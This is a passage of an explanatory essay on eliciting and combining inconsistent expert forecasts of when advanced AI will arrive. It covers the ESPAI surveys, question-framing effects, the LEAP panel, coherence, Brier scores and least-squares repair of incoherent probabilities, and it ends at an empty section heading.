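# Inconsistent expert forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive: how to elicit, combine and use them

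## Arrival dates as probabilities, and what makes forecasts inconsistent

Much of what people believe about when advanced artificial intelligence will arrive comes from AI experts, whom researchers have surveyed on the subject since at least 2009. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A companion question is about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which engineers could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

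Forecast dates depend on how the question is asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023, researchers who gave the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by certain years implied a 50% chance within 34 years, compared with 17 years for those who named the year themselves. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moves the dates by decades. People who work with such forecasts disagree about the remedy. Some would correct the answers and average them. Others would test the experts on questions with checkable answers and give more weight to those who do well. Some would take the conflict as a sign that the beliefs are vague and publish ranges. Others would leave the experts' views uncombined, or would prefer not to base policy on the numbers at all.

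Expert elicitation is an established way of turning expert judgement into probabilities. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, describes it as seeking "carefully reasoned judgments from experts about an uncertain quantity or process", often in the form of probability distributions. Analysts use it when data are scarce and a decision cannot wait for conclusive evidence, and *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* sets out a seven-step procedure for policy decisions of this kind. Morgan warns against treating it as a cheap alternative to doing the science. Methods vary widely. In *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, written at the research institute SRI International for the US Department of Defense, Stael von Holstein and Matheson (1978) recommend carefully interviewing one expert at a time, whereas the first ESPAI was an online form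 that took about 12 minutes. Neither theory nor experience so far does much to settle such choices. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, a review that included its own experiments, found little empirical evidence for almost any of them.

### A belief about a date is a curve

Someone who wonders when HLMI will arrive usually thinks many different years are possible. She may think it unlikely within five years, fairly likely within twenty and close to certain within a hundred. Her arrival curve gives, for every future year, the probability that HLMI will have arrived by then. Statisticians call this a cumulative distribution function and write it F(t) = P(T ≤ t), where T is the unknown arrival date. The probability of arrival between two years is the curve's height at the later year minus its height at the earlier one.

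Suppose a researcher, Dana, has a curve that passes through 10% by 2032, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2085. A surveyor can elicit these points with two kinds of question. In a fixed-year question, the surveyor names a year and asks for the probability that the event will have happened by then, so for 2045 Dana answers 50%. In a fixed-probability question, the surveyor names a probability and asks for the year by which the event is that likely to have happened, so for 50% Dana answers 2045. The year that goes with a given probability is called a quantile. Dana's 10% quantile is 2032, and her 50% quantile, 2045, is her median.

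On a graph with years along the bottom and probability up the side, Dana answers a fixed-year question by going up from the year to the curve and across to the probability. She answers a fixed-probability question by going across from the probability to the curve and down to the year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows that the raw ESPAI answers to any one question therefore fall on three vertical lines and three horizontal ones. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the first ESPAI, note that an ideal forecaster would supply the whole curve. The two question formats would then be logically equivalent, since they would only sample different points on it, but the survey's respondents did not treat them as equivalent.

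Respondents to these surveys don't draw a whole curve. For HLMI, AI Impacts asks each person either for the years by which HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, or for the probability that it arrives within 10, 20 and 40 years. Its analysts then fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers, and the respondent never sees it. The published curves are therefore partly the analysts' construction.

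An arrival curve also need not reach 100%. Someone who gives a 30% chance to HLMI never arriving has a curve that levels off at 70%, so she can't name a year when a surveyor asks when the probability will reach 90%. Some ESPAI participants answered such questions with "never" or "infinity", which the analysts recorded as 100 million years. A fixed-year question avoids this problem, because she can answer 70% for any distant year.

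### Coherence

A set of probabilities is coherent when it obeys the probability axioms. Stael von Holstein and Matheson list three of these. A probability lies between zero and one, and an event that is certain has probability one. If two events cannot both occur, the probability that either occurs is the sum of their probabilities. These axioms imply two constraints on probabilities for arrival dates.

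One requirement is that the curve never falls. Arrival by 2060 means arrival either by 2045 or between 2045 and 2060. These exclude each other, so the probability of arrival by 2060 equals the probability of arrival by 2045 plus the probability of arrival between the two dates, which cannot be negative. If Dana gave 50% for 2045 and 40% for 2060, she would be assigning minus 10% to the years in between, and anyone betting against her could exploit the mistake.

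The other, more general constraint is that an event is at least as probable as anything that implies it. If A guarantees B, then P(B) = P(A) + P(B without A), which is at least P(A). In the two ESPAI questions, HLMI implies FAOL if an occupation is a bundle of tasks, because machines that can do every task can then do every occupation. The FAOL curve can then never be below the HLMI curve, and its median can never be later. If Dana gives 50% to HLMI by 2045, giving 60% to FAOL by 2045 is consistent, but giving it 20% is not.

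How strictly this constraint applies depends on the wording of the questions. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues think that HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to mean that it is close, but they allow that respondents may see a looser connection. They also note that respondents answer the HLMI question, but not the FAOL question, on the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". Suppose Dana sees a 20% chance of a disruption that would rule out both events before 2045. Her 50% for HLMI then applies only to the other 80% of cases, so her overall probability of HLMI is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and an answer of 40% for FAOL is coherent. For an answer of 20% to be coherent, she would have to put the chance of disruption at 60%, which is a high figure to infer from an unstated assumption.

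Coherence is a weak test. Stael von Holstein and Matheson observe that people may give similar probabilities to a major war in the Middle East in the next month and in the next year. Identical answers break no axiom, since cumulative probability can stay level over time. But they imply that there is no chance of a war starting in the remaining eleven months, which hardly anyone believes.

### Calibration and the Brier score

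Dana could satisfy every axiom and still be badly wrong about HLMI. To judge accuracy, forecasters need outcomes to compare with her numbers.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If Dana gives 70% to each of a hundred events and seventy of them happen, she is well calibrated at that level. Likewise, across many quantities, the true value should fall below her 10% quantile about one time in ten. Experts tend to make their distributions too narrow. Stael von Holstein and Matheson report from long experience that true values land in the tails of experts' distributions, or entirely outside them, much more often than they should.

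The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions. A forecaster who gives every event the same middling probability can be well calibrated, but her Brier score will be worse than if she could also tell likely events from unlikely ones.

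HLMI is a single event, so even its arrival would allow only one check of each forecaster's accuracy. Evidence on accuracy has to come from sets of questions that resolve sooner and provide many outcomes to check. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues noted in 2017 that their respondents expected many narrower AI milestones within a decade.

### Four situations that look alike

Expert forecasts of AI may be called inconsistent because an expert contradicts himself, because the question format changes a group's answers, because experts disagree with each other, or because a belief is too vague to express as one number. Each problem calls for a different response, and published dates alone are often not enough to tell which one applies.

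Some experts contradict themselves outright. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 196 participants in the 2023 ESPAI gave probabilities that fell as the years went on. The researchers treated these answers as errors and removed them. An interviewer can find subtler contradictions only by asking about the same belief in two ways. In one exercise from the 1978 manual, the interviewer offers the expert a series of bets to find the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles of some quantity, say 200, 230 and 270. She then asks whether the expert would rather bet that the true value is between 200 and 270 or outside that range. Both should have a probability of 50%, so a coherent expert has no preference. If the expert prefers one bet, the interviewer explains the conflict and they go back over the answers.

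Experts can disagree without violating the probability axioms, because the axioms apply only to each person's own probabilities. Stael von Holstein and Matheson regard such disagreement as normal, since people with different information may assign different probabilities to the same thing. AI researchers' answers vary very widely even when everyone answers the same question in the same format. In the 2023 answers on the chance of HLMI within 20 years, Adamczewski puts the 15th percentile at 4% and the 85th at 75%.

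A framing effect is a difference in answers caused by the wording or format of logically equivalent questions. To detect one, AI Impacts randomly assigns each participant, with equal probability, to either fixed-year or fixed-probability questions for the whole survey. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, including how soon they expect HLMI. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the format caused the difference. Fixed-year questions have produced later dates in every ESPAI round with published results. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a difference in the same direction from a separate 2019 survey.

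Yet every participant in such an experiment may be consistent. Say Dana gets the fixed-probability format and names 2045 for 50%, while her colleague Omar gets the fixed-year format and gives 30% for 2045. Each may be coherent, and they may just disagree. We don't know what Dana would have said about 2045 in Omar's format. Comparing large groups given each format shows that some people would have answered differently in the other one, but not which people, or whether nearly everyone would shift by a few years or a minority by several decades. The contradiction appears only when a reader combines the two groups into one "typical expert", who then gives the same event both a 50% and a 30% chance. The same is true of the gap between HLMI and FAOL, since AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that those two questions went to different people.

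Dana may also have no exact probability to report. She may feel that the chance of HLMI by 2045 is somewhere between 20% and 60% and have no reason to prefer any figure in that range. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence and represent it with a set or range of probabilities. For an arrival date, that means a band of curves instead of a single line. Imprecision is different from uncertainty. Dana's original curve, with its long stretch from 2032 to 2085, shows a great deal of uncertainty but still gives one exact probability for each date.

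If Dana's belief is vague and she has to give one number, the format may well influence which one she gives. She might answer 30% when asked for the probability of arrival by 2045, but name 2045 when asked for the year by which the probability reaches 50%, and both answers would fall inside her range. If a survey shows each person only one format, researchers can't tell whether the format influenced people's answers within a vague range or distorted a precise belief. Adamczewski concedes that a purist could call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that the experts disagree, but still favours combining the answers because readers need a usable result.

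## How far AI researchers' dates shift with the question

In the surveys that give a figure, respondents expected a 29% to 57% shorter wait for HLMI, or something close to it, when asked fixed-probability questions instead of fixed-year questions. Asking about occupations instead of tasks had a larger effect, making the median date 69 to 104 years later. The surveys covered different groups and did not all measure the effect in the same way.

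### Years or probabilities

In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. They measured the effect of question format with a regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes to an outcome when the others stay the same. The outcome was the logarithm of the years until a person's 50% date for HLMI. The factors were question format, gender, citation count, seniority and the region where the person had been an undergraduate.

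The coefficient for the fixed-probability format was −0.34. Because the outcome is a logarithm, this format multiplied the expected wait by e^−0.34, or about 0.71. That shortened it by about 29%, so a wait of 40 years would become one of about 28. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of 0.17 and a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 49% shorter. Region made a much bigger difference, since researchers who had studied in North America expected to wait almost three times as long as those who had studied in Asia.

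The gap also appears in the raw answers, so the curves fitted for the regression did not create it. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, reports that people asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing typically said in 40 years, while those asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years typically said 30%. Grace also found that fixed-year questions produced later dates for most of the narrower tasks and occupations, and in earlier trials with workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

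The 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found a larger effect. In a regression that included demographic factors and features of the survey, the fixed-probability format made timelines 57% shorter, and question format was the only significant predictor. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues had contacted all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences. Of the 524 who responded, 296 gave usable forecasts. Most of the rest had skipped the forecasting questions, and the researchers excluded 12 whose probabilities did not rise over time. The milestone was easier than HLMI, since machines only had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

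That is about twice the 2016 estimate, but it doesn't show that the effect grew, because the two estimates used different milestones and regression models, and the 2016 figure has a very wide margin of error. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed the 2016 participants and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. They wanted to measure changes of mind, so they compared answers given in the same format both times. The comparison therefore doesn't show how one person answers when given both formats.

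AI Impacts ran its second round in the summer of 2022, with 738 respondents, and its third in October 2023, with 2,778, after extending its invitations from two publication venues to six. About one in six of those contacted took part each time. In 2023, answers to fixed-probability questions implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, or by roughly 2040, while answers to fixed-year questions implied 34 years, or roughly 2057. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues combined the two groups to get their published date of 2047. All three dates depend on how analysts fit and combine the curves. Adamczewski later reworked this analysis, as *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2024) describes.

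The 17-year gap between formats is larger than the 13-year fall in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023 that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported in their abstract. But the gap doesn't explain the fall, because both rounds used both formats. The later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was still shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. When the researchers compared only the fixed-probability answers, the fall was still highly significant (p = 0.0001). Surveyors can therefore detect a change in opinion by keeping the format constant, even if they don't know which format gives the better date.

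AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024. *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, but AI Impacts does not appear to have published them since.

The format effect does not always appear, even among AI researchers. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024 when an AI system with subjective experience would exist. They also used both formats but found no significant difference between them in people's median dates (p = 0.88).

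The typical answers in each format still differed, though in a different pattern. AI researchers given fixed-probability questions typically named 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%. Those given fixed-year questions typically answered 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. A straight line between the first group's answers for 2030 and 2050 gives about 18% by 2034, so the fixed-year group thought early arrival more likely but arrival by 2100 less likely. A test on medians can miss that kind of difference. Dreksler and colleagues also caution that nobody could answer "never" in the fixed-probability format, which may have made those dates too early.

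### Tasks or occupations

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to answer questions about either HLMI or FAOL. In all three rounds with published results, the FAOL group gave much later dates.

| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap is much smaller at the early end of the curves. The combined forecast from 2023 gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037. Trends in opinion can also look different depending on the question. Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date hardly moved, while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. Someone following only the FAOL question would have concluded that researchers had come to expect much slower progress in AI.

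On a literal reading, FAOL can't come after HLMI, because machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Grace regards this as a matter of logic. Both questions exclude cases such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage. Deciding what to do next and fitting the pieces of a job together are themselves tasks, so HLMI covers them too. FAOL is also easier to reach in one respect, since it only requires that such machines could be built.

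The answers about a single occupation are even harder to reconcile with the HLMI dates. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues report that, among respondents to the 2016 survey who had studied in Asia, those who answered the HLMI question put it 30 years away, while those who answered the occupation questions put the automation of one job, AI researcher, 109 years away. For respondents who had studied in North America, the figures were 74 and 124 years. So in both groups, people expected the automation of one job to take longer than others expected the automation of every task to take, including all the tasks in that job.

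Grace published the typical raw answers from 2016, which show the effects of format and wording together. Each column has answers from two groups, one for each format.

| Median answer in 2016 | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 200 |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% |
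| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% |
| Chance within 40 years | 30% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 3% |

Researchers' answers imply later dates when the question is about occupations rather than tasks, whether they are asked to name a year or to give a probability for a fixed year. Fixed-year questions also lead to later implied dates for both occupations and tasks. Those asked when there would be a 10% chance of full automation of labor typically said in 50 years, but those asked for the probability of it within 50 years typically said 3%.

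Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap between HLMI and FAOL. The gap is a framing effect only if respondents thought the two questions were about the same event, and there are several reasons they might not have.

One possible explanation is that only the HLMI question assumes science continues without major disruption. But a disruption would have to be almost certain to explain the 2016 answers. If HLMI implies FAOL, the chance of FAOL must be at least the HLMI answer multiplied by the chance of no disruption. The typical answers for 20 years ahead were 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL, so the chance of no disruption could be at most 0.01% ÷ 10%, or 0.1%. The fixed-probability answers are less extreme, but they still imply at least an 80% chance of disruption, because people gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years and FAOL only a 10% chance within 50. These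 calculations combine typical answers from different groups, so they do not describe any one person's beliefs. Still, it is hard to believe that AI researchers thought a major disruption to science was that likely, and that this affected their forecasts only when they were asked about jobs.

The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Before people reach the FAOL question, they estimate when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated and estimate a date for it. HLMI respondents do none of this. Thinking about particular jobs may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not, and naming an especially difficult job may lead people to give a later date for all jobs. Naming a difficult job can't explain the late date for AI researchers, though, because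 people estimate that date first.

In their 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues suggest two more explanations, based on their experience of testing the questions. One is that respondents might think of physical work when they consider occupations but not when they consider tasks. Robotics would then delay FAOL but not HLMI as respondents understood it. This may be part of the answer, but it does not fit well with the jobs respondents thought would be automated last. In 2023 the largest category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. An AI researcher's job does not involve much physical work either.

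The other suggestion is that people read FAOL as asking when employers will actually replace their workers, although they are told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. This would help to explain the late dates for AI researchers as well as for surgeons. Even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the FAOL estimate as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". If people who study these forecasts can read the question that way, some respondents who spent a minute or two on it probably did too.

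A surveyor could separate these explanations fairly easily by asking some respondents the FAOL question without the job questions before it, and others the HLMI question without the assumption about disruption. In the published ESPAI rounds, however, FAOL comes as part of a fixed sequence, so its wording and position always change together.

AI Impacts also estimated less directly when AI will reach human level. In 2023 it asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues then assumed that progress would continue at the same rate, which gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This is only weak support for the earlier dates, because each researcher was considering one area, and many areas could reach human level before machines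 can do everything.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) shows that a question's wording can also cause problems after people have answered it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts, has run the panel since 2025. It surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments).

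In its first wave, LEAP described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer. LEAP asked what percentage of its panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

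Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost sure that she will win. Similarly, an expert would answer 30% whether they were 51% or 99% confident that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario.

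The forum writer titotal then worked out how far apart the numbers could be, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025). In a slightly simplified version of the argument, Dana gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens, and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. That is her best answer if the institute scores forecasts by squared error, which titotal says it does. If it scored them by absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she thinks most likely, even though her belief about AI would be the same.

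The same arithmetic works backwards from the published figure of 23%. An expert who shared Dana's view of the panel and gave that answer would think rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. If she expected 10% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario wrongly, instead of 20%, her answer would imply a 16% chance. If she expected the whole panel to choose correctly, it would imply a 23% chance.

This also assumes that people answered the question as written. The item ran to three and a half pages, nearly all of it describing the scenarios, with no reminder of the question at the end. At least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. titotal suspects that many others simply gave their own probability of rapid progress, though nobody can tell from the answers how many did. If many did, the original report would have been closer to what they meant.

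In early December 2025 the institute changed the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario. A co-author, replying to Bouchard in a personal capacity, had already agreed to add that the scenarios were only the "best matching" of the three. But he continued to defend presenting the results as probabilities, arguing that the method relies on the wisdom of crowds and uses a group's later judgement as a proxy for the truth.

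According to titotal, Ezra Karger of the institute gave a more practical reason for asking about the panel. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, so a direct question could never be scored, but the panel's votes can be counted. Karger also imagined a panelist, Bob, who will say that progress was rapid whatever happens. Bob's forecast of his colleagues' answers is still useful, and the institute can reward him if it is accurate. Karger added that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, so an error in one piece did little damage.

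titotal accepted much of this, including that the rest of the report stood. But a question that is easy to score is not necessarily a good measure of what someone believes about AI. A person who expects the panel to split evenly may think that rapid progress is a coin toss, or that panelists will answer more or less at random. The suggested remedy is to ask for the probability of rapid progress directly and then add questions about the panel that can be scored. That would make the survey longer, but it would show how much of each answer was about AI and how much about other people's judgement.

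Bouchard also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI completes about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. With no slower option, respondents might treat this as the minimum and shift their other answers upwards. The report's author replied that anyone who expected less could still choose the slow scenario as the closest match, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached it. AI progress has since made the software part of the scenario look modest, but that doesn't show whether the scenarios anchored people's answers. Only a comparison with a different set of scenarios could settle that. The author said LEAP was running its own tests of framing effects and would publish more about them.

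### A median date with a condition attached

LEAP asked about AGI (artificial general intelligence) in its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then said when they expected this to happen, assuming it did. The median expert gave 80% for the first question and 2050 for the second, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster gave 80% and 2047.

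This two-part design solves a problem with ordinary fixed-probability questions, which have no good place for people who think the event may never happen. But it also makes the result easy to misread. The institute's own heading gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" and leaves the condition to the text below. The date of 2050 only applies to the 80% of cases in which the panel agrees before 2100. Multiplying the two answers gives the overall probabilities:

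| Year | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 75% = 60% |

The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them puts the unconditional median at about 2057. Leaving out the condition makes the forecast look about seven years earlier than it is.

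These figures are approximate, because multiplying the medians of two sets of answers need not give the median of the products. Suppose three panelists put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 60%, 80% and 100%. If there is agreement, they put the chance that it comes by 2050 at 50%, 90% and 20%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' overall chances are 30%, 72% and 20%, with a median of 30%. To get the exact figure, the institute would have to multiply each person's answers first and then take the median.

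Forecasters answer this item with a probability, unlike the item on rapid progress, so nobody has to convert a share of votes into one, but the event they are forecasting is still a vote by panelists. If AGI arrives in 2045 but most panelists don't accept that it has until 2050, the correct answer is 2050. A forecaster who expects a long argument over whether AGI has arrived should therefore give a later date than one who expects a quick consensus, even if they agree completely about the technology.

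It is also somewhat unclear what the panel would be voting on. The post's main text defines AGI as a commercially available system that can beat the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A footnote instead describes a system that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and does not mention cost. The best human is harder to beat than the 90th percentile, so the footnote could describe a later event.

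On the definition in the main text, AGI should be easier to achieve than HLMI. It doesn't require physical work or better performance on every task, and it can cost more than a human worker. Yet LEAP's experts put AGI at about 2057 without the condition, while the 2023 ESPAI respondents put HLMI at 2047. The order is the wrong way round, as it is for HLMI and FAOL. But the two surveys asked different kinds of experts, about two and a half years apart, and LEAP's date also includes time for a commercial release and a majority vote. Any of these differences could account for the ten-year gap. Nobody assigned people at random to the two questions, so there is no way to tell how much of the gap comes from the wording.

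## First view: correct the answers and average them

On this view, AI researchers know something useful about when HLMI will arrive, but survey questions distort what they report. Inconsistent answers are then measurement errors, which people who use the forecasts should correct. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, compare the task to land surveying. A surveyor assumes that the land has a definite shape even though her measured angles and distances rarely fit together exactly, and she adjusts the figures until they obey the laws of geometry. Inconsistent probabilities can likewise be adjusted until they obey the axioms of probability.

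Lindley and his co-authors assume that a person has, in some sense, coherent probabilities "that are distorted in the elicitation process". Asking about the same belief in several ways can then help. For example, someone could estimate the chance of an energy crisis directly, then estimate the chance of an oil embargo and the chance of a crisis with and without one, which together imply a second figure. If each method draws on information that the other misses, combining the two figures gives a more precise estimate, just as several compass bearings locate a point better than one. Fixed-year and fixed-probability questions would similarly give two estimates of the same arrival curve. The comparison with compass bearings is imperfect because a person remembers her last answer, so she can't repeat an estimate many times the way a surveyor can repeat a measurement.

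Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, who ran the first ESPAI, had a more modest reason for averaging the two formats. They noted that recent HLMI surveys had used fixed-probability questions, while psychologists studying forecasting had used fixed-year ones. They found "no clear guidance on which framing leads to more accurate predictions", so they gave both equal weight. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) also describes it as ambiguous which format was more accurate. Equal weights are a sensible default when we can't tell which format is better, but they would be hard to defend if there were good evidence that one was.

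### Why incoherence is costly

Suppose a panel's median answers are 30% for HLMI within 20 years and 2% for FAOL within 20 years. The two medians come from different respondents, as in ESPAI, but for now we'll treat the panel as one forecaster. We'll also assume that HLMI implies FAOL, which makes the two answers incoherent. We could still publish both, so why correct them?

The classic answer is a betting argument that goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. If the panel gives HLMI a 30% chance, 30 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if HLMI arrives in time. By the same reasoning, a ticket on FAOL is worth 2 cents. A bookmaker can then sell the panel an HLMI ticket for 30 cents and buy an FAOL ticket from it for 2 cents, which leaves the panel 28 cents down. If neither event happens, neither ticket pays and the panel loses the 28 cents. If both happen, the two $1 payouts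 cancel and the loss is the same. If only FAOL happens, the panel loses $1.28.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* has a simpler case. Someone gives 51% to a statement and 51% to its opposite, so she pays $1.02 for two bets that together return exactly $1. Each bet looks fair at her own odds, but together they guarantee a loss.

The argument assumes that people's beliefs commit them to buying and selling at these prices. A forecaster can avoid the loss by refusing to bet, and no ESPAI respondent is asked to hold both tickets. The argument applies more strongly to a government that adopts both medians, then plans its research budget around one and its pension system around the other.

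A second argument is based on accuracy instead of bets. It relies on proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster gets her best expected score only by reporting what she believes. Under the Brier score, which is proper, someone who believes an event has a 60% chance expects a penalty of 0.24 if she says 60% and 0.2425 if she says 65%. Absolute error is not proper, because she would expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying 60%, 0.47 for saying 65%, and only 0.40 for saying 100%.

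Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that for any incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set with a lower total penalty in every possible outcome. By contrast, no other set does at least as well as a coherent one in every outcome. De Finetti had worked with squared error. The 2007 proof covers every continuous proper score that is added up across events, and *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that the result does not depend on adding scores this way. So anyone who publishes 30% and 2% can know today that some other pair of numbers will turn out more accurate, whatever happens with AI. This is true even if nobody bets, and whether the two numbers came from one person or a thousand.

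### Finding the nearest coherent answers

Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi, in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, proposed a way to find a better set, which is to change the experts' numbers as little as possible while making them coherent. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, set it out as a least-squares problem, which an analyst can solve in four steps:

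1. List every event that anyone assessed, and work out which combinations of outcomes are possible.
2. Give each event an unknown probability, and require these unknowns to be coherent with one another.
3. For each answer, take the difference between the expert's number and the unknown for that event, and square it.
4. Choose the unknowns that make the sum of the squares as small as possible.

The example has three possible outcomes: neither event happens, only FAOL happens, or both do. The repaired probability of HLMI, h, therefore cannot exceed that of FAOL, f. The analyst chooses the h and f that minimize (h − 0.30)² + (f − 0.02)² under this constraint. Because the original answers of 30% and 2% violate it, the closest permitted pair has h equal to f. The sum is then smallest at the average of the two answers, so the repair gives 16% for both events.

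| Outcome within 20 years | Summed Brier score for 30% and 2% | Summed Brier score for 16% and 16% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither HLMI nor FAOL | 0.090 | 0.051 |
| FAOL only | 1.050 | 0.731 |
| Both | 1.450 | 1.411 |

A graph with the probability of HLMI on the horizontal axis and the probability of FAOL on the vertical axis shows why the score falls every time. The three possible outcomes are the points (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the coherent forecasts fill the triangle between them. The panel's forecast, (0.30, 0.02), lies outside the triangle. Its summed Brier score is its squared distance from the corner that represents the actual outcome, and moving it to the nearest point of the triangle brings it closer to all three corners. By Pythagoras's theorem, the score falls by at least the square of the distance moved, which is 0.14² + 0.14², or about 0.039.

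Any shared figure from about 15% to 21% would beat the original answers in all three outcomes, though, so the theorem doesn't single out 16%. Of the figures in that range, 16% has the largest guaranteed gain.

Averaging the answers from the two question formats is a simple case of the same method. In 2016, the typical answer for the chance of HLMI within 40 years was 50% in one format and 30% in the other. Both numbers describe the same event, so the repair has to replace them with a single number, and the closest to both is 40%. More generally, Predd and colleagues point out that the repair gives the same result as a plain average whenever everyone answers the same questions and each person's answers are coherent.

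This method gives a different result from a plain average when people answer different questions. Predd and colleagues imagine three experts who each assess only two of three events: p, q, and p and q together. Each expert's answers are coherent, but the average answer is 10% for q and 20% for the combination, which is impossible because the combination can't happen without q. The repair still works because a skipped question adds nothing to the sum of squares. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* develops the method so that experts can choose which events to assess. The same situation arises by design in ESPAI, which asks some people about HLMI and others about FAOL. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions* that four existing proposals for solving the general problem fail.

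With two events the arithmetic takes seconds, but with hundreds of related events the exact calculation becomes impractical. Predd and colleagues therefore correct the forecasts for one small group of closely related events at a time, and go through the whole set repeatedly. No pass can make the total Brier score worse, whatever the outcomes. Their program combined 1,598 forecasts in about ten seconds, while an earlier program had needed hours. Wang, Kulkarni and Poor later used a version that also weights people by their likely credibility. They applied it to nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election, from about 16,000 people.

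### How much repair improves real forecasts

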